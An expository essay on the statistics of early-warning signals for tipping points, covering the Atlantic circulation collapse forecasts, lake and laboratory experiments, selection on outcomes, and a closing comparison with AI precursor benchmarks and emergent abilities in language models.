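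Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, observe that climate researchers generally treat a signal as an indication that a tipping point is approaching. They warn against "transposing the conditional" and give the example of a car alarm, which will probably go off if a burglar breaks the window. When the alarm does go off, however, a passing truck is a more likely cause than a burglar. They propose using the odds form of Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior odds of an approaching tipping point by the likelihood ratio to get the posterior odds.

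### An example from a simple ocean model

They illustrate this with a model of the Atlantic overturning circulation. The circulation carries salty water north, where it cools, becomes dense and sinks. If the flow weakens, less salt arrives, the northern water becomes lighter and the flow weakens further. The model reduces all this to x, a scaled difference in salinity between two boxes of ocean. In its standard form the equation is

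dx = [μ − x(1 + η²(1 − x)²)] dt + σ dW

where μ is the inflow of fresh water, η² sets the strength of the salt feedback and the last term is random noise. The recovery rate works out as 1 + η²(1 − x)(1 − 3x). It is lowest at x = 2/3, where it equals 1 − η²/3, so the model has a tipping point only if η² is greater than 3.

Rietkerk and colleagues set η² to 7.5 for a circulation that tips and to 2 for one that weakens smoothly and reversibly. With η² at 2, the recovery rate can still fall from 3 to 1/3 as fresh water is added, which would raise the variance ninefold even though the system has no tipping point.

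They simulated 1,000 records of each version, computed the autocorrelation in moving windows of 70 points and took Kendall's tau of the result. They then supposed that a study of real data had found a tau of 0.3. By the usual test, which compares the record with randomised versions of itself, this would be significant at the 5% level. But taus close to 0.3 were much more common in the smooth version, where their probability density was 2.77, than in the tipping version, where it was 0.53. For the prior, they imagined experts who thought that no tipping point was twice as likely as a tipping point. The calculation is then

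likelihood ratio = 0.53 / 2.77 = 0.191

posterior odds = 0.191 × 0.5 = 0.0955

probability = 0.0955 / (1 + 0.0955) = 0.087

A statistically significant warning has lowered the probability of an approaching tipping point from 33% to 8.7%.

Rietkerk and colleagues stress that the calculation is hypothetical and supports no conclusions about the real Atlantic. They picked the tau of 0.3 arbitrarily, and each hypothesis is a single setting of one very simple model. The circulation also weakens in the smooth version, so the remaining 91% is not the probability that the circulation keeps its strength.

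Their methods section contains two slips, which don't affect the result but show how easy these mistakes are to make. They describe 0.191 as moderate evidence for the tipping model, but a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. They also divide 0.53 by the sum of the two densities and call the answer, 0.16, the probability of the signal if a tipping point is approaching. This transposes the conditional, because 0.16 is the probability of an approaching tipping point given the signal, for someone who began with even odds.

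### Why a significant signal can count against tipping

A significance test shows only whether a stable system would often produce such a high tau, not whether a system close to tipping would produce it or whether something else would produce it more often. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are three hypotheses and that tau follows a normal distribution under each.

| Hypothesis | Mean tau | Standard deviation | Probability density at 0.3 |
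|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is changing | 0 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Smooth, reversible weakening | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.99 |
| Approaching a tipping point | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.54 |

Only 2.3% of unchanging systems reach a tau of 0.3, so the result is statistically significant. A researcher who considers only two hypotheses, that the system is unchanging or that it is approaching tipping, and starts by treating them as equally likely, will put the probability of tipping at 60%. Adding smooth weakening as a third equally likely hypothesis cuts that to 11% with the same data. Rietkerk and colleagues point out that, in general, leaving out plausible alternatives makes the probability of tipping too high.

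The probability of tipping also depends on whether the researcher uses the exact value of tau or only the fact that it reached a threshold. Knowing only that tau was at least 0.3 makes tipping more likely relative to smooth weakening, because 98% of tipping systems and 50% of smoothly weakening ones reach that value. But a tau of almost exactly 0.3 is evidence for smooth weakening over tipping, because a system close to tipping would usually have given a stronger signal.

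Real records have many such alternatives. Measurements become more numerous and more accurate over time, which changes both variance and autocorrelation. A single volcanic eruption can also change both. In a climate simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, which include the large Samalas eruption, Rietkerk and colleagues found a significant rise in autocorrelation over 20% of the Earth's surface and in variance over 24%. Both figures are far above the 5% one might naively expect from chance, but below the 30% needed for significance when the test accounts for neighbouring places varying together.

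Researchers who disagree about the value of the signals now agree on part of this. In a correction to their article *Warning for climate tipping without compromising credibility*, Rietkerk, Haasnoot and van Vuuren (2026) report that Niklas Boers and his co-authors accept that slowing down can occur, and cause false alarms, in systems whose stable state moves in proportion to the forcing.

### Where a prior could come from

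The probability of an approaching tipping point depends as much on the prior as on the signal. This table gives that probability for three priors and three likelihood ratios.

| Likelihood ratio | Prior 5% | Prior 10% | Prior 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.191 | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5 | 21% | 36% | 71% |
| 20 | 51% | 69% | 91% |

Rietkerk and colleagues suggest taking priors from climate models, ancient climates and expert judgement. The models mostly support a low prior for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. In an earlier systematic search, only a minority of the comprehensive models showed abrupt shifts, mostly under the highest emissions. The glaciologist Jonathan Bamber said a study of 34 models strongly suggests that the circulation is not close to a tipping point today or in the near future, although it weakened in every case. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has called a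 collapse this century "very unlikely", which it defines as a probability of at most 10%. With a prior of 10%, a signal would need a likelihood ratio of 171 to make collapse 95% likely.

But the models may be too stable. Modellers tune them to a historical record in which the circulation did not collapse, and the models represent the sinking of dense water poorly. The threshold is also very uncertain. Van Westen (2026) cites a best estimate of 4°C of global warming, with a range from 1.4°C to 8°C. The circulation would already be close to a threshold at the low end of that range, but would be safe for a long time if the threshold were at the high end.

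Ancient records show that large changes in the circulation are possible, but many of them happened in an ice age, with large ice sheets around the North Atlantic. Their frequency then is a poor guide to their frequency now. Rietkerk and colleagues propose looking instead at earlier warm periods, which are more like the present but few in number.

Expert judgement can combine all this evidence, but the prior has to be based on evidence other than the signal. An oceanographer asked today about the Atlantic will have read the papers that report rising autocorrelation, so using their answer as a prior would count the same data twice.

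The hypothesis must also include the time remaining before the tipping point, because the expected tau differs between a system ten years away and one five hundred years away. Rietkerk and colleagues held this time fixed in their example and recommend that real applications simulate a range of times, weighted by how plausible each one is. In an early test with a full climate model, *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found signals up to 250 years before a simulated collapse, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Direct, continuous measurements of the real circulation began in 2004.

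Finally, tipping can have more than one outcome. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, describes a simple model in which the circulation can stop in one part of the northern Atlantic and continue in another. A forecaster could not tell from slowing down alone whether a partial or a full collapse was coming. He also calls the forecast a "zero-shot" problem, meaning that nobody can check the method on earlier cases of the same kind, and concludes that it needs a very strong theoretical basis.

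### A date for the collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The most public dispute over such forecasts began in July 2023, when Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen published *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* in *Nature Communications*. Because the record of direct measurements is short, they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. Variance and autocorrelation rose above their earlier range around 1970 and stayed above it.

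The fold model they fitted to this record assumes that conditions have worsened at a constant rate since 1924 and will continue to. The 95% confidence interval for the tipping year was 2034 to 2128 in the preprint and 2025 to 2095 in the published paper. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024), in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, reported two coding errors, one of which had shifted the estimate by eight years. The corrected estimate is 2065, with an interval of 2037 to 2109. A second method, based on the trends in variance and autocorrelation, gives 2057.

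The Ditlevsens wrote that they predicted tipping "with high confidence", provided the model was approximately correct. They argued for the fold on the grounds that the model fits the temperature record well and that the circulation follows the same curve in many climate models when fresh water is slowly added. They acknowledged that a collapse might be only partial.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, applied the Ditlevsens' method to a system that cannot tip, a check that had been missing. They generated 10,000 records from a linear model with a falling average and random disturbances that became more correlated over time. No record should have produced a tipping date, but the Ditlevsens' method gave one for all of them. Extrapolating the autocorrelation gave a date for about three-quarters of the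 records, and a third method, designed to allow for changing disturbances, gave one for about half.

The data were also a problem, because the temperature record that the Ditlevsens used has few early measurements. The procedure that fills the gaps reduces the variance there, so part of the later rise in variance is artificial. With other temperature records and other stand-ins for the circulation, Ben-Yami and colleagues obtained collapse dates that extended beyond the year 4700. When they allowed for uncertainty in the observations, the dates ranged from 2050 to never.

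Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026) renewed the criticism after the correction, in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*. They replaced the Ditlevsens' quadratic equation, which always has a tipping point, with a cubic equation, which can have a tipping point or not, depending on its parameters. The cubic equation fitted the record at least as well, and its best fit showed a smooth weakening with no tipping. They then simulated 1,000 records from this best fit and applied the Ditlevsens' method to them. The method typically predicted a collapse in the middle of the 21st century, although the simulated circulation was not going to collapse.

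They also found that the interval is too narrow even if the fold is real. The method penalises small values of one parameter, and this penalty largely determines the late end of the interval.

| Analysis | 95% range for the tipping year |
|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, original | 2025–2095 |
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, corrected | 2037–2109 |
| The same, subtracting the global average once | 2075–2288 |
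| Morr and colleagues, without the penalty, original code | 2042–2834 |
| Morr and colleagues, without the penalty, improved code | 2042–5108 |
| Morr and colleagues, Bayesian version | 2055–2512 |

The Ditlevsens do not appear to have replied to these criticisms beyond correcting the code. When the paper came out, the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf said it should be taken seriously because several approaches had reached similar conclusions. Panahi, Kong and colleagues (2024) have since added another in *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, which puts a potential collapse between 2040 and 2065. But agreement between methods is good evidence only if they would disagree, or give no date, when no collapse was coming. Ben-Yami and colleagues showed that two of the methods they tested usually give a date even when no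 collapse is coming.

Ben-Yami and colleagues still regard the evidence that the Atlantic circulation has lost stability as significant, but they distinguish this from a forecast, which needs many more assumptions. Boers, a co-author of both critiques, had himself reported early-warning signals in the circulation in 2021. The evidence for lost stability is less secure than it was, however. Morr and colleagues found two mistakes in how the Ditlevsens had averaged the temperatures, and with these corrected, the record no longer passed the Ditlevsens' own test for raised variance and autocorrelation. *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (2026) adds that current climate models show no slowing down of the circulation in their simulations of the historical period. One reason it gives is that the climate may be changing too fast for the theory to apply, a problem that Clarke and colleagues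 also raised.

### What follows from assuming a tipping point

Using a model that always has a tipping point is equivalent to setting the prior probability of collapse to 1 in the odds formula. The prior odds are then infinite, and no data can reduce them. Researchers can use such a model to estimate when a collapse will happen, but not whether it will.

To get the probability of a collapse by a given year, one has to multiply the probability a model gives by the probability that the model is right. The Bayesian version by Morr and colleagues has a median tipping year of 2122, so it gives a 50% chance of tipping by then. Someone who thinks the fold model has a one-in-three chance of describing the Atlantic should put the chance of tipping by 2122 at about 17%, plus whatever they allow for another kind of collapse.

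In Morr and colleagues' comparison of the two equations, the cubic equation scores 5 points better on the Bayesian information criterion, a standard measure for comparing models. This corresponds roughly to a likelihood ratio of 12. The record therefore gives no support for building a tipping point into the model from the start. It does not make a tipping point 12 times less likely, however, because the cubic equation allows for one too.

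Readers can also transpose the conditional when they interpret the Ditlevsens' 95% interval. A 95% confidence procedure should produce an interval that contains the true date in at least 95% of repetitions, whatever that date is. This does not mean that the true date has a 95% chance of lying in the one interval computed. Assigning that probability would require a prior, and Morr and colleagues argue that the Ditlevsens in effect used one without stating it, because the penalty works like a strong prior on the parameter. The procedure also fell short of 95% coverage: in simulations with a true tipping year of 3924, the original code produced intervals that almost never contained that year.

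### When a low probability justifies an alarm

Whether to raise an alarm also depends on how large the loss from a collapse would be compared with the cost of preventing it. Even a small chance of collapse can justify suspending a harvest, for example, if losing the fish stock would be bad enough. At the 8.7% probability in the toy example, the loss would have to be at least about 11.5 times the cost. Rahmstorf said of the Atlantic circulation that this is a risk we want to rule out with 99.9% certainty. Taken literally, this means acting even at a probability of 0.1%, which makes sense if the loss would be at least 1,000 times the cost of prevention.

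At such a low threshold, the signal hardly affects the decision. If the prior is 5%, evidence as unfavourable as that in the toy example, with a likelihood ratio of 0.191, would lower the probability of collapse to 1%, which is still ten times the threshold. The case for acting would rest on the prior and the size of the loss. Rietkerk and colleagues and the Ditlevsens' critics all support cutting emissions now, whether or not the circulation is near a tipping point.

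False alarms also do harm that a simple comparison of cost and loss can leave out. Rietkerk and colleagues worry that if predicted collapses don't happen, people will take the rest of climate science less seriously. The press release for the 2023 paper, which Scimex reproduced as *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*, said that the collapse could come at any time from 2025 onwards. The correction has since moved that date to 2037. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object that talk of tipping points conveys urgency without giving people a meaningful basis for action. Morr and colleagues say that scientists should not give the public or policymakers any specific time frame for a collapse.

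These objections apply most strongly to predictions of when a system will collapse. A decade without a collapse cannot refute a statement such as "we put the chance at 5%, and a collapse would be disastrous", and a government can weigh that statement against the cost of acting.

Signals would matter most for expensive measures that make sense only if a collapse is fairly likely, such as rebuilding a region's farming and heating for a much colder climate. If such a measure costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking only when the probability of collapse is above 20%. Starting from a prior of 5%, a signal would need a likelihood ratio of almost 5 to raise the probability that far. Whether rising autocorrelation is that informative depends on how often it also appears in systems that do not tip.

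## What happens when systems that did not tip are included

Controlled experiments avoid selection on the outcome because researchers decide in advance which systems will deteriorate and then analyse all of them. They have done this with dozens of laboratory populations and a handful of lakes.

### Laboratory populations

In the *Daphnia* experiment that also supplied the 16-observation record for the likelihood test, John Drake and Blaine Griffen gave some populations less and less food and kept others in constant conditions. They reported in *Nature* in 2010 that four indicators showed the approach of extinction as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, in advance. The populations in constant conditions did not show these patterns. Drake and Griffen also needed these controls to interpret the signals properly, because young populations fluctuate while they settle, which made the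 warnings harder to detect without a comparison group.

Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, measured both kinds of error. They kept *Didinium*, a single-celled predator, in small tubes and fed each population about 300 *Paramecium* a day. In 26 populations they reduced the food to zero over 10, 15 or 20 days, and all 26 died out. Another 11 received the full ration throughout. The researchers tracked seven indicators, including autocorrelation, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and average body size, which may change in a stressed population before its numbers fall. They combined these indicators in every possible way and raised an alarm when an index rose far enough above its running average.

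With the alarm threshold at one standard deviation, more than 50% of the signals were false positives. At two standard deviations, the false positive rate fell to about 10% and the indices detected up to 65% of the collapses, so an alarm had a likelihood ratio of about 6.5 at best. Most of these alarms would have been right because 70% of the populations in the experiment were starving. But the researchers chose that share, so it can't be used to estimate the prior for wild populations.

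The 10% is also a rough figure. A single false alarm among 11 stable populations would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to 41%. The figure also applies to about a month of daily counts, and Clements and Ozgul point out that even a stable system will cross a fixed threshold if someone watches it for long enough. If every check had an independent 2.3% chance of a false alarm, 30 checks would produce at least one about half the time. Successive values of a real index resemble each other, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows more slowly, but it still grows with more checks.

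### Whole lakes with a reference lake

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) tried the same thing on an entire food web. The researchers used two nearby lakes, one full of small plankton-eating fish and the other dominated by largemouth bass, which eat small fish. In 2008 and 2009 they added 42 adult bass to the first lake, which had started with 39, and left the other alone. The bass bred, the small fish declined, and by August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of algae.

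Sensors recorded chlorophyll, a measure of algae, every five minutes. Carpenter and colleagues calculated variance and recovery rates from daily values over the preceding 28 days. In the manipulated lake, variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, and the recovery rate stayed close to zero for weeks at a time. The reference lake showed no such pattern. The researchers put the warning more than a year before the food web had finished changing. That lead time is measured to the end of the change rather than its start, and the lake already held about 1,300 young bass by late August 2009.

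The reference lake is a good control for the weather, which affected both lakes alike, but a weaker one for stability, because it was already in the bass-dominated state that the other lake was moving towards. An undisturbed lake full of small fish would have been a better comparison. In the three years before the experiment, chlorophyll had varied slightly less in the manipulated lake than in the reference lake, so the later difference was new. But the experiment cannot give error rates because it had only one lake of each kind, and Carpenter and colleagues say they designed it to make detection as easy as possible.

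In later experiments, ecologists fertilised lakes to produce algal blooms. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, measured how conditions varied from place to place. Variance and correlation between neighbouring places changed as predicted before the bloom, with no discernible change in an unfertilised lake. Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, brought together six cases, each of one lake fertilised for one summer, and five led to a bloom.

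In that conference talk, Wilkinson and colleagues reported a warning before all but one of the blooms. The published paper, *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole-lake experiments* (2018), reports a warning before every bloom, between 1 and 57 days ahead. With so few blooms, reclassifying a single result can raise the detection rate to 100%. Even five detections out of five are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 48%. The shortest warning, one day, would also be of little use to a water company.

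The most informative result from these lakes comes from *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*, which pooled the years with and without added nutrients. Alarms based on the standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times more frequent when a lake was heading for a bloom than when it was not, depending on the variable measured. These figures can be used as likelihood ratios. A ratio of almost 5 would raise a 5% prior to 20%. Only some of the variables exceed that ratio, but an alarm from one of them could justify a fairly expensive precaution.

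Autocorrelation alarms were no more frequent before a bloom than at other times for any variable, even though the data were about as good as field data get. This matters beyond lakes because the evidence for critical slowing down before the ancient climate shifts comes mainly from autocorrelation.

The standard deviation may also have risen without autocorrelation simply because algae fluctuate more when there are more of them. Jäger and Füllsack simulated six kinds of smooth growth with random noise proportional to the current level. In four of the six, the standard deviation rose and autocorrelation did not, although none of the systems could tip. A manager who wants to know about a bloom might not mind, but an alarm triggered this way would be evidence of growth, not of lost stability.

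### Acting on an alarm

In *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017), Michael Pace and his team fertilised one lake gradually and another continuously, and left a third unfertilised. They stopped adding nutrients to the first lake when its indicators crossed alarm boundaries set beforehand. According to the University of Virginia's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*, the algae there soon declined to levels like those in the unfertilised lake, while the continuously fertilised lake developed a large bloom. The university reported that the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

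The boundaries were fixed in advance, so nobody could adjust them to fit the result, a safeguard that few retrospective studies have. The experiment also answers the practical question, left open by the 2011 study, of whether an alarm can come early enough for a remedy to work.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the alarm was accurate, because the team stopped adding nutrients and so could not see whether the first lake would otherwise have bloomed further. The third lake shows what continued fertilising can do, but it has a different history. Cutting off the nutrients would probably have reduced the algae on any date, with or without an alarm. To measure false alarms in managed lakes, experimenters would have to ignore some alarms at random and see what followed.

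### Baselines for systems without replicates

None of this is possible for the Atlantic circulation, because there is only one. In *From patterns to predictions*, a comment in *Nature*, Boettiger and Hastings (2013) observed that controls and replicates are rarely available for natural systems, and that researchers cannot call a signal abnormal until they know how the system normally behaves. They wrote that no one had yet used the theory to predict a natural catastrophe.

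They proposed two substitutes for the missing control. Researchers could compare a system with its own past, which requires a lot of data from well before any threshold. Such comparisons can easily mislead, because an unrecorded change in how people sampled a lake or managed a fishery can look like a change in the system. Or researchers could simulate the control, for instance by running a lake model once with a constant number of predators and once with a rising number. The likelihood test is a version of this. In his blog post *Tipping Points Comment In Nature*, Boettiger says the aim was to point out open questions, not to rule out the signals.

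The results of an early-warning method can depend heavily on its baseline. In *Using the Theory of Alternate States in Ecosystems*, Tamar Atwell and colleagues describe daily measurements from three Ohio lakes in the summer of 2023 and an alarm method that needs a lake in normal condition for comparison. East Twin Lake could serve as the baseline because it had no bloom and the least variable algae. Compared with that baseline, the method gave alarms for West Twin Lake before the peak of each of its two blooms. It also gave alarms for Sandy Lake all summer, but these did not seem to correspond to changes in the lake's algae.

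Sandy Lake had more algae than the other two lakes that summer, and perhaps normally does, so a method calibrated on a clearer lake may treat Sandy Lake's ordinary fluctuations as abnormal. Choosing East Twin after seeing that it had no bloom also relies on information that a manager in May would not have had.

### Long-term field records

Most monitoring data are observational, but Gsell and colleagues (2016) noted that researchers had hardly tested the signals on long records from natural waters, despite successes with models, ancient climates and experiments. They applied four common indicators to five freshwater ecosystems that had gone through sudden and lasting changes with well-understood causes. Signals appeared in most of the ecosystems, but the four indicators seldom agreed with one another. All five systems had changed, so this test has the same selection problem as the climate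 records. That selection should have made the indicators look better, but their results were still inconsistent.

Burthe and colleagues (2016) included records without a sudden change. They searched long series of abundance data for plants and animals at several levels of the food chain, looking for turning points and for significant rises in variance or autocorrelation. They then sorted the results into three outcomes.

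| Outcome | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal with a turning point | 9% | 13% |
| Signal without a turning point | 53% | 47% |
| Turning point without a signal | 38% | 40% |

These shares imply that variance gave a signal for about a fifth of the turning points and autocorrelation for about a quarter. Only about one in seven variance signals and one in five autocorrelation signals accompanied a turning point. The 53% and 47% are not false positive rates in the usual sense, because the three outcomes leave out the stretches in which nothing changed and no signal appeared. Without a count of those stretches, we can't calculate how often a stable population produces a false signal.

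The study may also make the theory look worse than it is. *Early warning indicators in aquatic ecosystems* (The Applied Ecologist, 2015) explains that Burthe and colleagues assumed that nonlinear changes indicated a change of regime. But a population can turn from growth to decline because the weather or the fishing changed, with no loss of stability beforehand. The 38% and 40% therefore probably include some changes that we shouldn't expect an early-warning signal to precede.

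*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) used plankton records from lakes around the world and classified how each lake had changed before testing classic and newer indicators. It found few critical transitions, and different levels of the food web in the same lake often changed in different ways. Most indicators did no better than chance. Methods that combined several variables did slightly better than those using one, and a recent machine-learning model did poorly. Performance also depended heavily on how the researchers processed the data.

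They conclude that ecologists should move away from critical transitions and try to predict losses of resilience more generally. The scarcity of true transitions supports this conclusion. An analysis of 24,452 US lakes over 34 years found that climate affected the amount of algae in 34% of them, and that 13% of these, or about 4.4% of all the lakes, had the potential for a regime shift. If 4.4% were the prior probability, an alarm with the likelihood ratios from the fertilised lakes would raise it to between 10% and 28%.

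*Lack of Critical Slowing Down* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) found 16 strong rises in variability in 115 years of Dow Jones data, and no crash followed seven of them.

### Methods tuned to past events

Even a study with proper controls can overstate how well a method will work on future events. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* that researchers can find accurate signals of past tipping points by choosing the right variable, filter and threshold, but that the same choices may give false alarms or miss tipping points in the future.

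The microcosm experiment is an example of how this can happen. Seven indicators can form 127 combinations, and Clements and Ozgul scored all of them on the same populations. The best had a detection rate 60 to 70 percentage points above its false positive rate within individual treatment groups. Suppose instead that all 127 were worthless and independent, and that each raised an alarm in 30% of declining populations and 30% of stable ones. In a comparison of nine declining populations with 11 stable ones, the best combination's detection rate would still exceed its false positive rate by roughly 50 points by chance. The real combinations are not independent, because they share the same seven indicators, so chance alone would have produced a smaller gap. The best one also performed fairly consistently across the three rates of decline. Still, its score on a new batch of tubes would probably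 be lower, and Clements and Ozgul call their choice of index preliminary.

A fairer test settles on a method first, then applies it to cases that were not used to choose it. Ashwin and colleagues say the method should predict whether the system will tip within a stated period, given only the data up to now. Like some forecasts of a tipping date, their method extends the straight-line trend in the squared recovery rate, but only to the end of that period. It predicts tipping if the line is below a threshold at that point.

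They tried it on a simple system with folds at λ = −2 and λ = 2:

dx = (3x − x³ + λ) dt + η dW

Here λ is the changing condition and the last term is weak random noise. In every run λ rises smoothly from 0. In some runs it levels off at 3, past the fold, and in others at 1, well short of it. The comparison used 100 runs that tipped and 100 that did not.

These are much better controls than systems in which nothing changes. In the runs that stop at 1, the recovery rate still falls from 6 to about 4, which raises the variance by about half. A test that only checked whether variance had risen would give many false alarms, so the method has to predict whether the recovery rate will keep falling. Ashwin and colleagues found that it can do this well when conditions worsen steadily.

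They then show how the skill can disappear. Conditions may stop worsening or reverse after the forecast. The system may still be too far from the fold for the straight line to apply. Or a part of the system that had been recovering quickly may become the slowest part, so that the earlier trend was measured on the wrong part. The most difficult case is a cascade, in which a slow system tips and pushes a faster one over its own threshold. The faster system may give no useful warning until the slow one is already tipping, which leaves little time. An indicator with an excellent record over decades could therefore fail to warn of the most important event.

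Climate models allow a similar check on more realistic systems. *On the robustness of Early Warning Indicators* (Christiansen and Yang, 2026) examined simulations with known tipping points in the Atlantic circulation, the waters south of Greenland and sea ice. The results were generally sensitive to choices such as how large a change must be to count as a warning, and whether it is measured against an early part of the same simulation or against a control run in which nothing pushes the climate to change. In some cases the indicators changed significantly only after the tipping point.

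An unforced control can show how often an indicator rises in a steady climate. The real climate is warming whether or not any part of it will tip, so forecasters also need the false positive rate in simulations that warm and do not tip. These simulations would correspond to the runs that Ashwin and colleagues stopped at 1.

### How far selection explains the gap

The field results look very poor beside the 67.8% of published papers that reported a warning, but the best laboratory microcosm indices came close, detecting up to 65% of collapses. Clements and Ozgul also reported how often the alarms were false, which the 67.8% figure does not show.

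Leaving out systems that did not tip cannot explain the low detection rates in the field. A researcher who studied only the turning points in Burthe and colleagues' data would have found a signal for about 20% to 25% of them, far below the 67.8% of papers counted as positive. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since a paper could count as positive without any transition, but the gap is too wide for this form of selection to be the main cause.

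Short and noisy records are a likelier explanation for poor detection. In Boettiger and Hastings's simulated comparisons, which involved no selection, variance detected only 5% to 25% of declining systems at a 5% false positive rate. The lake experiments had far more data. Carpenter and colleagues could fill their 28-observation window in four weeks, whereas an annual survey would need 28 years, and conditions rarely change slowly enough for that.

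Autocorrelation failed even in the intensively monitored lakes, so better data would not solve everything. The theory may not cover many real changes, and some may even give the opposite signal. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe models of "critical speeding up", in which a slow change narrows the valley instead of flattening it. As the transition approaches, recovery becomes faster and both variance and autocorrelation fall.

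The selective reporting that Dakos and colleagues suspected probably also widens the gap. Simulations by Jäger and Füllsack show how much one choice in the analysis can matter. Variance and autocorrelation rose together in 11 of the 24 combinations of trend and noise they tabulate, none of which could tip. Removing the trend eliminated all of these false alarms.

Choosing cases by their outcome mainly hides false alarms. In Burthe and colleagues' data, about six in seven variance signals had no matching turning point, and a study that started from the turning points would have missed all of these false alarms.

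## Whether AI precursor benchmarks chosen after the fact have the same weakness

False alarms can go uncounted in AI safety too. AI developers want notice that a model is about to become capable of something dangerous, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A test of the dangerous ability itself gives no notice, since a model passes it only once it has the ability. Developers therefore also run easier or narrower tests and take a high score as a sign that the dangerous ability is close. These tests are precursor benchmarks. (A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for scoring AI models.)

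### How developers use precursor benchmarks

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model that reaches one of these levels could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it has no safeguards. Google uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to each level. It also sets alert thresholds, meant to be crossed early enough that no model reaches a level unnoticed between two full assessments. When a model crosses a threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the level and prepares a response.

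If the model turns out to be far from the capability level, the developer may respond in part by moving the threshold. This is sensible, but the developer should also record the false alarm, because otherwise the precursor's history will eventually contain only successes.

Other developers work in a similar way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 companies and finds that most of their policies compare test results with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, discusses "leading indicators" that can give early warning of new capabilities. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI requires its tests to measure capabilities that "closely track the potential for severe harm". How closely a test tracks the harm is partly an empirical question,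 and hindsight can distort the answer.

The comparison with ecology is an inference. The nearest link in the AI literature is *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025), which cites the 2009 review by Scheffer and colleagues. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) makes a complaint very similar to Boettiger and Hastings's but cites no ecology. Howe says researchers had proposed early-warning indicators for AI capabilities but had never scored them as forecasts, with a known false alarm rate and control cases in which the capability never appeared.

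### Studying only capabilities that appeared suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance as models grow and then jumps. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until it had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The paper's main text shows eight such graphs.

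Wei and colleagues also sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large crowd-sourced collection of tests, and listed the results in an appendix. Someone who saw only those eight graphs, without the appendix, might conclude that most abilities arrive suddenly.

| Pattern as models grew | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance, then a jump | 67 | 32% |
| Smooth improvement | 58 | 28% |
| No model better than chance | 45 | 21% |
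| Other, such as noisy scores or no relation to size | 40 | 19% |

The 45 flat tasks matter most for judging a warning signal. Wei and colleagues looked at one candidate, cross-entropy loss, on six tasks where Google's LaMDA model had shown a jump. This loss falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. In all six tasks, it was already falling while the model's answers were still no better than chance.

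Six out of six is a perfect detection rate, although with so few tasks the true rate could be as low as 54%. The result gives no false positive rate, because all six tasks ended in a jump. If the loss also improved on most of the 45 flat tasks, that improvement would be nearly useless for predicting which task would jump next. This may well have happened, because on the three multiple-choice tasks among the six, larger models assigned higher average log-probabilities to the wrong answers as well as the right ones, so some of the improvement had nothing to do with knowing the answer. Wei and colleagues concluded that their analysis offered no straightforward way to predict a jump.

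A task on which scores have stayed flat is also a less definite negative than a lake that stayed clear, because a later model may learn it. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters. PaLM, a later Google model, succeeded at 540 billion. A precursor benchmark whose scores rose before GPT-3 would have looked like a false alarm in 2020 and a success in 2022. Counting false alarms in AI therefore requires a deadline by which the capability must appear.

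The jumps depend partly on how researchers score the answers. Critics pointed out in 2023 that if an answer has ten parts, and a model gets each part right with probability p, the chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. On a graph, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although p rose by the same amount at each step. The critics found that two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench.

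This does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a model can give more probability to the right option without getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. A smooth curve may therefore describe something other than the ability in question. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), summarising later work, concludes that carefully chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity.

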